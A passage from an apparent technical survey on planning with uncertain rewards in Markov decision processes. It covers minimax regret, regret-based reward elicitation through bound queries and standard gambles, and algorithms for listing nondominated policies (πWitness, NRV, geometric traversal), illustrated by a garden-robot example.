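Other criteria also require a common unit, and maximin requires a common zero point as well. If we add 5 to every reward of the candidate with ℓ = 0, including the shed's, every policy gains 10 under that candidate, because the discounted visits always total 2. The candidate's ranking of policies stays the same, and so do the regrets, because the best policy gains as much as the chosen one. But after the change, going to the lawn guarantees 10 and going to the yard guarantees only 4, so maximin switches from the yard to the lawn.

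### The influence of extreme candidates

The candidate set also has to be bounded. If the lawn's reward had no upper limit, every policy with some chance of going to the yard would have unlimited regret. If the yard's reward had no upper limit either, every policy would have unlimited regret, so they would all tie under the criterion.

Even when the set of rewards is bounded, the choice can depend heavily on the bounds. If the upper bound U on the lawn's reward is above 4, the robot should go to the lawn with probability (U − 4)/U. That is 0.6 for U = 10, 0.75 for U = 16 and 0.996 for U = 1,000. So if the designer chose 1,000 only to be safe, the robot will almost always go to the lawn because of a reward that nobody considers likely.

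Anderson and Zachary, in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, observe that many public-sector planners like minimax rules, including minimax regret, because the rules don't require probabilities for scenarios. They warn, however, that applying these rules can cause problems. Someone who has reasonable probabilities can maximise expected value instead. Regan and Boutilier object that this doesn't limit the worst loss, and add that minimax decisions are often easier to compute. But this isn't true of choosing a single policy in an IRMDP, where maximising expected value only requires solving an ordinary MDP for the average reward.

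Minimax regret makes the robot less likely to go to the lawn as the possible loss there grows. Giving up a guaranteed 4 for a guaranteed 1.6 can seem reckless, but if the lawn might ruin the robot and the reward there could be as low as −100, the possible losses from going with probability x are 104x and 6(1 − x), and the robot should go only about 5% of the time. Someone who can't accept even that risk can add a minimum guaranteed value as a constraint, or use maximin.

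Regan and Boutilier expect the user to tighten the initial bounds by answering questions, and they use the minimax regret solution to decide which bounds to ask about.

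## Asking whether a reward exceeds a bound: the 2009 experiments

Once the planner has found the minimax regret policy, only new information about the reward can lower the worst possible loss. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* uses bound queries, which ask whether a particular reward is at least a given number. In the garden, where the yard is worth 4 and the lawn between 0 and 10, the minimax regret is 2.4. Suppose the planner asks whether the lawn is worth at least 5. If the answer is yes, the lawn is always worth more than the yard, so the regret drops to 0. If the answer is no, the lawn is worth between 0 and 5. A robot that goes to the lawn with probability x then loses 4x if the lawn is worth 0 and 1 − x if it is worth 5. These losses are equal at x = 0.2, which gives a minimax regret of 0.8.

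Each answer adds one inequality to the constraints on the candidate set. For a threshold c, a yes adds −r(s, a) ≤ −c and a no adds r(s, a) ≤ c. Each involves only one reward, so an interval set remains an interval set. If the user isn't sure, the planner can instead require the reward to be within some small distance of c.

After each answer, the planner recomputes the minimax regret policy, and it stops when the regret is low enough. If the lawn is really worth 3 and the planner always asks about the midpoint of the interval, the exchange goes as follows:

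| Question | Answer | Interval left | Probability of the lawn | Maximum regret | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | [0, 10] | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| At least 5? | No | [0, 5] | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| At least 2.5? | Yes | [2.5, 5] | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| At least 3.75? | No | [2.5, 3.75] | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum regret never rises, because a smaller candidate set gives the adversary fewer options. The actual loss can still rise, as it does after the second answer.

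Asking whether the reward exceeds 4 would have identified the better choice immediately, because the better choice switches at 4. But when many rewards are unknown, the switching point for one depends on the others. Asking about the midpoint is a simple default that halves the interval whatever the user answers.

### Replacing the number with a gamble

A bound query seems to require a numerical judgement, which people typically find harder than comparing outcomes. Decision analysts avoid such judgements by using the standard gamble, a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery over two others. In *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues use it for single decisions such as choosing a rental car.

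Suppose the robot's best possible outcome in one step has reward 10, and the worst, a step in the shed, has reward 0. A lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the shed otherwise has expected reward 10p. If the user prefers one step on the lawn for certain, then the lawn's reward ℓ is at least 10p. To ask whether ℓ is at least 5, the planner sets p = 0.5. In general, p is the threshold minus the worst reward, divided by the best reward minus the worst.

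Using the same two reference outcomes in every question also puts all the answers on one scale, which minimax regret needs to compare losses. The user still has to judge a single step rather than a long stay.

### Which reward to ask about

The 2009 paper compares two rules for choosing the next question. Both ask about the midpoint of a reward's interval and differ only in which reward they select. The first rule, halve the largest gap, selects the reward r(s, a) with the largest gap Δ(s, a) between its upper and lower bounds.

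Narrowing every interval must eventually reduce the regret. Suppose no interval is wider than Δ and the planner chooses the best policy for the midpoints. Each true reward is within Δ/2 of its midpoint, and the discounted visits total 1/(1 − γ), so the planner misjudges the value of any policy by at most Δ/(2(1 − γ)). It may overestimate its chosen policy and underestimate another by that amount, so the regret is at most Δ/(1 − γ).

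This guarantee can require many questions. With γ = 0.95, it limits the loss to 1 only when every gap is at most 0.05. If 50 rewards each start with a gap of 10, reaching 0.05 takes eight halvings per reward, or 400 questions in total.

The current-solution rule concentrates on rewards that matter to the present decision. Let f be the occupancy frequency of the minimax regret policy, and g that of the adversary's policy, which is the best policy for the reward under which f has its largest regret. The rule selects the pair with the highest score

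max(f(s, a), g(s, a)) · Δ(s, a).

Suppose the garden also has a compost heap worth between −100 and 0. Going there can never beat going to the yard. The rule that halves the largest gap still asks four questions about the heap before it asks about the lawn. Under the current-solution rule, the heap has score 0 because neither policy goes there, and the first question is about the lawn.

The score can still favor a useless query. Every policy starts in the shed and visits it once, so the shed's reward can't affect the choice of policy. But if that reward had a gap of 30, the first query would be about the shed, because the score depends on how often f and g visit a state, not on the difference between the two. Weighting the gap by that difference would avoid this.

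Boutilier and colleagues had already tested versions of both rules on single decisions. On small problems, the current-solution rule reduced regret in almost as few questions as a method that takes much longer to compute, which tries out every midpoint question and both of its answers. On a car-rental problem with 150 unknown numbers, the current-solution rule lowered the average minimax regret from 18% of the best achievable value to under 2% in 80 questions. Halving the largest gap did poorly there because its questions were about combinations of features that no available car had.

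### Fifty unknown rewards

For the first 2009 experiment on MDPs, Regan and Boutilier generated 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions, 50 unknown rewards and a discount factor of 0.95. They drew a true reward function at random and placed random bounds around each of its entries. A computer then used the true rewards to answer every question correctly. They combined each of the two question rules with both maximin and minimax regret, which gave four procedures.

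Minimax regret with the current-solution rule did best. On average, it reduced the maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions, or fewer than two per unknown reward. It found a near-optimal policy in under 50 questions, but needed more to prove that the policy was good.

The procedure generated no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. Minimax regret with the largest-gap rule determined the reward function much more precisely, reducing the total length to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly.

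Except in the earliest stages, minimax regret with the current-solution rule produced policies with a higher guaranteed value than the maximin procedures did, although maximin optimises guaranteed value. The difference came from the choice of questions. When Regan and Boutilier paired the current-solution rule with maximin, they weighted the gaps only by the visits of the maximin policy. In the garden, that policy goes to the yard, so the lawn gets a score of 0 and the planner has no reason to ask about it. With minimax regret, the rule also uses the adversary's policy, so the planner can ask about opportunities the robot is currently passing up.

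### Proving that a policy is optimal without knowing the reward

A policy is optimal for certain once its maximum regret is zero, and this can happen while most intervals are still wide. Compare a policy with frequencies f to a rival with frequencies g. The rival's advantage is

r·g − r·f = Σ r(s, a) · (g(s, a) − f(s, a)).

On an interval set, the adversary can choose each reward separately. It picks the upper bound wherever the rival policy goes more often than the chosen policy, and the lower bound wherever the rival goes less often. If no rival earns more than the chosen policy even under these rewards, the chosen policy is optimal for every candidate reward.

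Three kinds of uncertainty about the reward don't affect this test. Uncertainty about a reward that both policies collect equally often cancels out. If the chosen policy collects a reward more often than its rival, the reward's upper bound is irrelevant. For example, when the yard is worth 4, it makes no difference whether the lawn is worth 5 or 10. If only the rival collects a reward, its lower bound is irrelevant.

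In the garden with the compost heap, the two intervals have a total length of 110. If the user says that the lawn is worth at least 5, the total falls only to 105, or 95% of the original, but going to the lawn is now provably optimal. The remaining uncertainty would matter only for other decisions.

### Dividing resources between two servers

The second experiment concerned a computing system that shifts resources between application servers as demand changes. Regan and Boutilier used two servers, three levels of demand for each and three units of resource. The nine combinations of demand and ten ways to allocate the units make 90 states. Each action sets the next allocation, so there are ten actions and 900 state-action pairs.

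The "user" here is a server, which has to run an optimisation and simulation to work out how useful a given amount of resource would be. Each question therefore takes a lot of computing time instead of human effort, and it is easier to assume the answers are accurate than it would be with a person.

With minimax regret and the current-solution rule, the maximum regret and the actual loss were almost zero after 200 questions, fewer than one question for every four pairs. On average, the planner asked about 106.5 different pairs, or 12% of the total. With maximin and the same question rule, the questions covered just over 68% of the pairs, and the results were worse on every measure. The planner computed regret with the linear relaxation, so the low maximum regret is an estimate, not a proven value.

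The comparison with 900 pairs also makes the problem look larger than it is. The reward is the sum of the two servers' utilities minus the cost of moving units between them. Each server can have zero to three units and face three levels of demand, so there are only 24 utilities in total. The experiment gave every state-action pair an independent interval, so an answer about one pair did not narrow the intervals of other pairs that depended on the same utility. Two hundred questions amount to about eight per utility. With constraints linking the rewards, far fewer questions might have been enough, but the set of possible rewards would no longer have been a simple set of intervals.

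### Mistakes and the difficulty of the questions

Neither experiment involved people, who can answer incorrectly. A single wrong answer can permanently remove the true reward from the candidate set. Suppose the lawn is worth 3, but the user mistakenly says it is worth at least 5. The planner calculates a regret of 0, stops asking and sends the robot to the lawn, where it loses 1.

Later answers would not reveal the mistake, because every threshold lies strictly inside the current interval, so either answer is always consistent with what the user said before. Boutilier and colleagues point out that people often form their preferences while answering, which can make them inconsistent, and that users may need a way to change an earlier answer. The 2009 paper leaves noisy answers to future work.

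The standard gamble is also demanding. In *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity*, Ock, Lim and colleagues (2017) asked 407 members of the Korean public to value descriptions of liver disease. In the gamble, participants chose between living with the disease and a treatment that would either restore full health or kill them immediately. 125 participants gave answers that ranked a more severe group of conditions above a milder one, compared with 84 when they rated the conditions from 0 to 100. Part of the difference may be because each participant valued five conditions by gamble and only four by rating, so the gamble left more room for contradictions.

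*Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents* reports more favourable results. In that study, 139 of 144 participants completed the standard gamble and 110 called it very easy, though people can find a question easy and still answer it inconsistently.

Even careful and consistent answers can mislead if people don't weigh probabilities as the planner assumes. *Preference Elicitation for Risky Prospects* (Hines and Larson, 2010) examines users who overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, a pattern psychologists have often observed. Under its weighting function, a 50% chance counts as about 42%. A coin toss between 10 and 0 then feels worth 4.2 instead of 5, so a user who values the lawn at 4.5 prefers it to the coin toss. The planner wrongly concludes that the lawn is worth at least 5. If the yard were worth 4.8, the planner would wrongly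 send the robot to the lawn and calculate a regret of 0.

In their simulation, Hines and Larson asked standard gambles until the minimax regret was at most 0.01, on a scale where the best outcome has utility 1. The actual regret exceeded the guarantee in 31.5% of runs, and in 12.5% it did so by more than 0.1. They chose decisions with probabilities near 0 and 1 because the distortion is strongest there, so these figures show that the guarantee can fail but not how often it would fail in practice.

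They also designed questions whose answers don't depend on how the user distorts probabilities. These questions worked well in simulation, but they required an average of 14 extra questions to set up, and the user has to name an outcome that makes two lotteries equally attractive. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* also considers bound queries potentially hard to answer, and asks users to compare collections of rewards instead.

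## Policies that are optimal for some candidate reward: 2010 to 2012

Finding a minimax regret policy requires computing the maximum regret of a series of policies, and in 2009 each computation meant solving a slow mixed-integer program. In 2010, Regan and Boutilier replaced that program with a list of nondominated policies, those that are optimal for at least one candidate reward. White and El-Deib had searched for the same policies in 1986, and Hazen's potentially optimal options are the counterpart for single decisions.

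The list of nondominated policies is enough for the adversary. For any reward r it picks against the planner's policy f, the best rival g is an optimal policy for r, which makes g nondominated by definition.

Once g is fixed, the product r·g is linear in r. The planner can therefore take each listed policy g in turn and solve a small linear program:

maximise (g − f)·r subject to Ar ≤ b.

The largest result is the maximum regret of f. In the garden, where the yard is worth 4 and the lawn's reward ℓ is between 0 and 10, a robot that goes to the lawn with probability 0.6 and to the yard otherwise has value 1.6 + 0.6ℓ. This is at most 2.4 less than the yard's value, at ℓ = 0, and at most 2.4 less than the lawn's, at ℓ = 10, so its maximum regret is 2.4.

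Regan and Boutilier tested this on random MDPs with 3 to 7 states and 5 actions. With the list of nondominated policies already available, computing minimax regret took roughly a tenth as long as with the mixed-integer method. Xu and Mannor had proposed a single linear program containing the whole list, but solving it took more than 100 seconds when the list had over 1,000 policies.

### How the policies divide the candidate set

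Let V(r) be the highest value that any policy has under r. Each policy's value is linear in r, so V is the maximum of linear functions and is therefore convex and piecewise linear. In the garden, V stays at 4 until ℓ reaches 4 and then rises with ℓ.

With two unknown rewards, the pieces become areas. Suppose the garden also has an orchard whose reward o can be anything from 0 to 10, regardless of the lawn's reward ℓ, so the candidate set is a square. The yard is best in the corner where ℓ and o are both at most 4, which is 16% of the square. The diagonal ℓ = o splits the rest into two regions of 42% each, one where the lawn is best and one where the orchard is. All three regions meet at the point (4, 4).

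The same happens in any reward polytope. A policy's region is the set of rewards for which it is optimal, meaning it does at least as well as every other policy. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the reward, so the region is a polytope too. The regions cover the whole candidate set and overlap only at their boundaries. On a boundary, every mixture of the neighbouring policies is also optimal, but the algorithms need to list only one policy per region.

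### πWitness: a local change, a witness and a new policy

Regan and Boutilier's algorithm for building the list is called πWitness. They adapted it from a method for problems with hidden states, where value is linear in the probabilities of those states. It works as follows:

1. Pick any candidate reward, find its optimal policy by ordinary planning, and put that policy on the list.
2. Take a listed policy and change it locally: if the process starts in state s, take a different action a once, then return to the policy.
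3. Look for a witness, which is a candidate reward under which the changed policy has a higher value than every policy on the list.
4. If there is a witness, find the optimal policy for that reward, add it to the list, and repeat step 3. Otherwise try the next local change.
5. Stop when no local change to any listed policy has a witness.

Let f[s] be the occupancy frequencies of the policy when the process starts in s. The changed policy has frequencies

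f′ = f + β(s) · (e + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)·f[s′] − f[s]),

where e counts the one visit to the pair (s, a) and the sum runs over the next states s′. (The 2010 paper prints f instead of f[s] at the end, which would compare a start in s with an average start.) The formula assumes that every state has some chance of being the starting state. Step 3 is the linear program

maximise δ

subject to

- δ ≤ f′·r − h·r for every policy h on the list
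- Ar ≤ b.

If the largest δ is positive, the r that achieves it is a witness. In the garden with the orchard, the robot has a choice only in the shed, so the search is short:

| Policies on the list | Change in the shed | Witness (ℓ, o) | δ | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | Go to the lawn | (10, 0) | 6 | Lawn |
| Yard, lawn | Go to the orchard | (0, 10) | 6 | Orchard |
| Yard, lawn, orchard | Any | None | – | None |

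Step 4 adds the optimal policy for the witness instead of the changed policy because the changed policy may not be optimal for any candidate.

The algorithm doesn't stop until the list contains an optimal policy for every candidate reward. Suppose the list has no optimal policy for some candidate reward r. Then the listed policy with the highest value under r isn't optimal, so some local change improves it, by the same result that underlies policy iteration. The changed policy has a higher value under r than every policy on the list, so step 3 would have found a witness.

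The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of nondominated policies. It grows faster than linearly in the number of nondominated policies, because each listed policy adds a constraint to every witness program. Minimax regret is therefore easy to compute for any class of MDPs with polynomially many nondominated policies. In the worst case, though, all kⁿ deterministic policies of an MDP with n states and k actions could be nondominated.

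### Crossing from one region to the next

In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim give a faster way to build the list of policies. They start from the inequalities that define the region of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. These inequalities, which an observer can also derive from a user's behaviour, do not refer to any other policy on the list.

The algorithm starts in one region and tries to cross each of its sides. To cross a side, it reverses that side's inequality, keeps the others along with Ar ≤ b, and looks for a reward that satisfies them all. If it finds one, it computes the optimal policy for that reward by ordinary planning and checks whether the policy is new. For example, the yard's region is given by ℓ ≤ 4 and o ≤ 4. Reversing the first inequality allows rewards such as ℓ = 7 and o = 2, for which the lawn is best. The lawn's region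 has the sides ℓ ≥ 4 and ℓ ≥ o, and reversing the second leads to the orchard.

All the regions are connected, so the algorithm can reach each of them by moving between neighbours. Its linear programs don't include the policies found so far, and a hash table lets it check whether a policy is new in constant time. For a given MDP, the total running time is therefore linear in the number of nondominated policies. In Oh and Kim's experiments, this made the search orders of magnitude faster than πWitness. The algorithm steps a small margin past each boundary to avoid landing on it, so it may miss a region thinner than that margin.

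Later work on MDPs with several objectives also avoids most of the planning. The candidate rewards there are all the positive weightings of the objectives. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove that neighbouring optimal policies almost always differ in only one state. Exceptions require exact ties, such as two identical rooms whose best actions switch at the same weight. After solving one ordinary MDP, their algorithm only has to evaluate policies that differ from a known policy in a single state.

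*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) shows that the same structure holds for long-run average costs. It also shows that any compromise between two neighbouring policies needs randomness only in the state where they differ. The garden robot, for example, needs to toss a coin only in the shed.

### Why few unknown rewards matter more than few states

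How long the list gets depends mainly on the number of unknowns in the reward. Regan and Boutilier measured this on random MDPs whose reward is a sum of contributions from yes-or-no attributes, with two unknown numbers per attribute. The figures are averages over 20 MDPs:

| States | Attributes in the reward | Unknown numbers | Nondominated policies | πWitness running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
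| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.06 s |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 7.2 | 0.4 s |
| 64 | 2 | 4 | 11.3 | 4.9 s |
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.1 s |
| 64 | 2 | 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 s |
| 64 | 3 | 6 | 760 | 20 min |
| 64 | 4 | 8 | 6,116 | 22 h |

The first three rows come from an experiment that varied the number of states, and the others from one that varied the reward. Regan and Boutilier define the reward's dimension as the number of attributes in the first experiment, where it is two, and as the number of unknown values in the second. The two rows with 64 states and two attributes therefore describe the same setting, and their results are close.

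Increasing the number of states sixteenfold roughly tripled the number of nondominated policies, while using four times as many unknowns multiplied it by about 3,000. The number also varied widely between MDPs of the same size. With six unknowns, the standard deviation was 707, almost as large as the mean.

When every state-action pair has its own unknown reward, even tiny problems can have many nondominated policies. Some of the MDPs with at most seven states had more than 1,000. Adding states creates many more policies, but if the reward has only a few unknowns, most of those policies are never optimal. A designer who wants to keep a large IRMDP manageable should therefore describe the reward with a few features rather than merge states, provided those features capture what the user cares about.

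Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, prove a related result for lists that need only be nearly optimal. They fine-tune language models for weighted combinations of rewards such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, so each policy on the list is a separate model. For d rewards, their algorithm needs at most

d · (2 + (6/μ)·log(1/α))^(d−1)

policies to cover all weights, where μ and α set the allowed relative and absolute error. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, but d is in the exponent. If the tolerances make the bracket equal to 50, for instance, the bound is 100 policies for two rewards, 7,500 for three and 500,000 for four. These are upper limits, and the algorithm trains a new model only when the existing ones don't provably cover some weights.

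### The cost of leaving policies out

The planner doesn't need the complete list to get a good policy. Let V′(r) be the highest value that any policy on a shortened list has under r. Regan and Boutilier define the error of the shortened list as

ε = max over r in R of (V(r) − V′(r)).

Suppose the garden has a bench instead of the orchard, with reward 2.2 + 0.5ℓ. The bench is the best choice only when ℓ is between 3.6 and 4.4. A list with only the yard and the lawn has an error of 0.2, which occurs at ℓ = 4, where the bench is worth 4.2.

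Regan and Boutilier prove that the minimax regret computed from a shortened list is too low by at most ε. They also prove that the resulting policy has a maximum regret at most 2ε above the true minimax regret. The reason is that a shortened list lowers the computed maximum regret of any policy, but never by more than ε. Let f be the policy that looks best with the shortened list, and let f* be the true minimax regret policy. Then

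true regret of f ≤ computed regret of f + ε ≤ computed regret of f* + ε ≤ true regret of f* + ε,

where "regret" means maximum regret. So the extra loss is in fact at most ε if the planner can choose any policy. The bound of 2ε also covers planners that choose only among mixtures of the listed policies.

Regan and Boutilier keep the unexplored policies in a queue and first examine those that raised V′ most when πWitness added them, to make a short list as good as possible. They tested this on 30 random MDPs with 256 states, 5 actions and six unknowns. After 500 policies, the relative error in minimax regret was below 2%, and each minimax regret computation took less than 0.4 seconds on average. Generating the 500 policies took just under two hours, but a planner can do this once, before the user answers any questions.

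Oh and Kim build short lists without linear programs, by moving through the candidate set along random straight lines and collecting the policy of each region they cross. On problems with 64 states and an average of 10,697 nondominated policies, their method brought the error in minimax regret below 10% in 19 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for πWitness. But it needed about 575 policies, compared with 56 for πWitness, and a longer list slows every later regret computation. The straight-line method brought the error below 1% in 33 seconds, while πWitness did not reach that level within the 20-minute limit.

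### Pruning and adding policies between questions

πWitness doesn't report how large ε is while it runs. In the test with 256 states, Regan and Boutilier could measure the error only because they had computed the exact minimax regret beforehand. Their 2011 paper introduces a method that does provide a bound, the nondominated region vertex (NRV) algorithm.

NRV divides the set of candidate rewards by which listed policy is best. Within each part, V′ is linear and V is convex, so the gap V − V′ is convex and is largest at a corner. NRV finds the optimal policy at every corner and adds the one from the corner with the largest gap to the list. It repeats this until no gap exceeds a chosen limit, which is then a proven bound on ε.

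In the garden with the orchard, suppose the list starts with only the yard. The corners of the square have gaps of 0, 6, 6 and 6. NRV adds the lawn, which is optimal at (10, 0), and this divides the square at ℓ = 4. The corners (0, 10) and (4, 10) still have gaps of 6. Adding the orchard reduces both gaps to 0, and the list is complete.

On random MDPs with 128 states, Regan and Boutilier found that 500 policies reduced the error to well under 1% of its initial value. NRV was faster than πWitness on small problems, but its advantage shrank as the number of unknowns rose from six to eight.

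When the user answers a question, the candidate set shrinks, and some listed policies may no longer be optimal for any remaining reward. For example, if the user says that the orchard is worth at most 3, going there can never be best, because the yard is worth 4. Removing such policies speeds up the regret computation and makes room for new ones. The planner can often avoid testing a policy for removal by storing the reward for which it first found that policy. As long as that reward is still a candidate, the policy stays on the list. The planner runs NRV on the smaller candidate set to find policies to add.

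Regan and Boutilier tested this on a system that helps people with dementia complete everyday tasks such as washing their hands. The system can wait, give prompts of increasing strength, or call a caregiver. Its reward has 12 unknown numbers, including the value of finishing the task and the penalty for interrupting the person. The questions are bound queries. The starting list contained less than 5% of the nondominated policies, few enough for the planner to compute minimax regret within one second. The planner could spend ten seconds updating the list while waiting for each answer.

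With a fixed list, the upper bound on regret stopped falling after about 40 questions, at 18% of its initial value. If the list doesn't contain an optimal policy for the true reward, part of the error remains however many questions the user answers. With an updated list, the planner found the optimal policy after about 60 questions, or five for each unknown number. The bound fell to 20% of its initial value after about 12 questions with the updated list, compared with almost 35 with the fixed list.

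A list computed in advance can also serve many users, because it doesn't depend on any one person's preferences. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, compute an approximate list once and then ask each user to compare policies on it. They compared this with interactive value iteration, which asks its questions during planning and has to start again for each user. The results are for 128 states and 50 simulated users, with similar final errors for both methods:

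| Reward dimensions | Questions per user, list | Questions per user, interactive | Total time, list | Total time, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 100 s | 502 s |
| 3 | 16.0 | 42.2 | 14,567 s | 350 s |

Using the list reduced the number of questions in both cases. It also reduced computing time with two dimensions, but with three the computation took about 40 times as long.

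### Small sets of policies prepared in advance

Lutz and colleagues look for a short list for a different reason: people have to prepare the policies before the true model becomes known. A rescue team, for instance, has to practise its plans before it knows which roads a disaster has blocked. The task is to choose k policies such that the best of them loses as little as possible in the worst model:

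minimise over π₁, …, πₖ the maximum over models M of the smallest regret that any πᵢ has in M.

If the models differ only in their rewards and the possible rewards form a polytope, this worst loss equals the error ε of the list π₁, …, πₖ. The approximation error from 2010 therefore measures how well a set of policies would do if the user revealed the reward before the robot set out.

Lutz and colleagues prove NP-hardness for deterministic policies, even for k = 1, by encoding a logical formula as a list of MDPs. Each clause of the formula becomes one MDP, and the action in each state sets one variable to true or false. The policy earns a reward of 1 in an MDP if the chosen values satisfy its clause. A policy with zero regret in every MDP therefore exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies the whole formula. These MDPs differ in their transitions, so the proof doesn't cover lists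 in which only the rewards differ.

The exact algorithm KAPS uses an outer search to divide the MDPs into k groups and an inner search to find the best policy for each group. Both searches discard any branch that provably can't beat the best solution found so far. For k = 1, KAPS proved its solution optimal on 9 of 13 test problems within five minutes, compared with 3 for an earlier mixed-integer method.

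In one machine maintenance benchmark, only the rewards vary, across 18 combinations of repair and replacement costs. With k = 2, KAPS solved every version to proven optimality in about 100 seconds or less, including versions with 501 states or 100 cost combinations.

When there is more than one policy, checking regret on a finite list of rewards can miss higher regret at other rewards. The regret of a single policy is convex in the reward, so a limit that holds at the corners of a polytope also holds everywhere inside. The maintenance benchmark includes the four extreme cost combinations, so its limit for one policy also covers all the costs in between. With two policies, a limit that holds at the corners can fail inside. In the garden with the bench, the yard and the lawn together have zero regret at ℓ = 0 and ℓ = 10, but a regret of 0.2 at ℓ = 4.

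The nondominated policies also aren't always the right ones to prepare. If the bench's reward falls to 1.5 + 0.5ℓ, the bench isn't optimal for any possible value of ℓ. But its maximum regret is 3.5, compared with 4 for the lawn and 6 for the yard, so by that measure it is the best choice for a robot that can't randomise.

Engelen and colleagues study small sets of policies when the transition probabilities lie in a polytope. In that setting, even checking a claimed limit on the regret of a given set is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real numbers. When the rewards lie in a polytope, a single deterministic policy g is enough to refute such a claim, because one linear program can find a reward under which g beats every policy in the set by more than the limit.

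They also let the system choose among the prepared policies while it runs, based on what it observes. A planner in an IRMDP can't do this because it doesn't observe the rewards, so the user has to choose. Kim and colleagues suggest offering the prepared models as a menu for people who can't specify weights. If someone considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, a model trained with those weights may not behave as they expect.

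## Advice from a user and questions about trade-offs: 2018 to 2026

A user who watches the robot drive to the yard can more easily say that it should have gone to the lawn than judge whether one step on the lawn is worth at least 5. Benavent and Zanuttini studied how a planner can use such advice in a linear IRMDP, their name for an IRMDP whose candidate set is a polytope. They consider this restriction natural and common, because it covers every case where a designer gives an interval for a state's reward instead of an exact number.

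Each piece of advice becomes a condition on the reward function. The planner keeps the candidate reward functions that meet the condition, computes a new minimax regret policy, and can show it to the user for further advice. In optimal action advice, the user names the best action in a state. In a weaker kind, the user says only that a particular action is at least as good as the one the robot's current policy takes there. For this, the user has to see what the robot does but needn't know the best action, which helps when a task is complicated. Both kinds assume that the robot would go on to act as the user wants, so the user doesn't need to know which reward functions remain candidates.

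### Why advice about one action can leave a non-convex set

Ng and Russell showed that a complete policy gives linear inequalities on the rewards. Advice about a single action may not give linear inequalities, because the action's value depends on what the robot does next, and the best way to continue changes with the reward.

Suppose the shed has two exits. One leads to the yard, which is worth 4. The other leads to a gate with reward 0, where the robot turns to the lawn or the orchard and then stays there. Their rewards ℓ and o each lie between 0 and 10. The robot arrives one step later than it would in the yard, so with γ = 0.5 the two routes through the gate are worth 0.5ℓ and 0.5o. If the user says that the robot should take the gate, then

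0.5 · max(ℓ, o) ≥ 4, or max(ℓ, o) ≥ 8.

The rewards (10, 0) and (0, 10) both satisfy this condition, but their average (5, 5) doesn't, because each route through the gate is then worth only 2.5. The remaining candidates form an L-shaped region, which no list of linear inequalities can describe.

If the user adds that the robot should turn to the lawn, the policy is complete and the conditions are linear, namely ℓ ≥ 8 and ℓ ≥ o. If the user chooses the orchard instead, the conditions are o ≥ 8 and o ≥ ℓ. The L-shaped region is the union of these two polytopes.

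Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same structure for an observer who sees only a trajectory. A trajectory shows the user's choices only in the states it visits, so the observer must keep every reward for which some completion of the policy is optimal. In their experiments, they used one arbitrary completion instead of the whole union, which keeps the set convex but can exclude the true reward. In the garden, the observer could keep only the rewards that favour the orchard when the user prefers the lawn. Comparisons between two complete trajectories, like those of Larian and colleagues, avoid the problem because neither trajectory leaves a later choice open.

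### Planning with advice

Benavent and Zanuttini found that Regan and Boutilier's mixed-integer program can handle optimal action advice with one extra constraint. The program's switch I(s, a) equals 1 if the adversary's policy takes action a in state s. Adding

I(s, a) = 1

restricts the adversary to rewards for which the advice is correct. The solver still chooses all the other switches, so it covers every way of completing the policy. For the weaker kind of advice, the planner adds Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b), where b is the robot's current action. This is linear because the program already treats the Q-values as unknowns. The master program doesn't change, since it uses only the list of rewards found so far.

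Filling in the gap in the L doesn't change which policy minimises the maximum regret. A policy's regret is convex in the reward, so its maximum over the L equals its maximum over the smallest convex set containing the L, which is the part of the square where ℓ + o ≥ 8. With several pieces of advice, however, the planner can't fill in each set separately and then intersect them, because the intersection may include rewards that are far from satisfying all the advice.

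Correct advice may also leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. In the example, going to the yard loses at most 1, which happens if the lawn or the orchard is worth 10. This is still true after the user recommends the gate. A robot that takes the gate could lose 2.5 if it then turns at random, and 5 if it always turns the same way. The minimax regret policy therefore still goes to the yard, despite the advice. Once the user adds that the robot should turn to the lawn, the regret falls to 0.

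### Naming the outcome the user hopes for

Benavent and Zanuttini describe a similar failure with a navigation device. A driver prefers road Y to the shorter road X because Y passes a canyon, although rain may hide the view. If the driver only tells the device to take Y, it would start on Y and switch to X as soon as possible. If the driver adds that the aim is to see the canyon, the device can stay on Y until the driver has seen it.

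They call this gain-risk successor advice. The user names an action a in state s and the next state s′ that maximises

P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′) + (1 − P(s′ | s, a))·V_min,

where V is the value under the user's optimal policy and V_min is the value of the worst state. The expression equals V_min plus P(s′ | s, a)·(V(s′) − V_min), so the user names the outcome with the largest product of its probability and its advantage over the worst state.

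Suppose a lottery gives a 1/4 chance of winning 100 and a 1/2 chance of winning 10, and the worst state is worth 0. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives 25 and 5, so the user names the large prize. If the large prize were 15, the products would be 3.75 and 5, and the user would name the small one. The user advises playing in both cases, so only the named outcome helps the planner compare the prizes.

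Subtracting V_min keeps the user's answer from changing when the same constant is added to every value. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and has a 1% chance of winning 101. Winning is worth 100 and losing −1, so without the subtraction, multiplying probability by value gives 1 and −0.99, and the user would name winning. Adding 101 to every value would leave the best policy the same, but the products would be 2.01 and 99, and the user would name losing.

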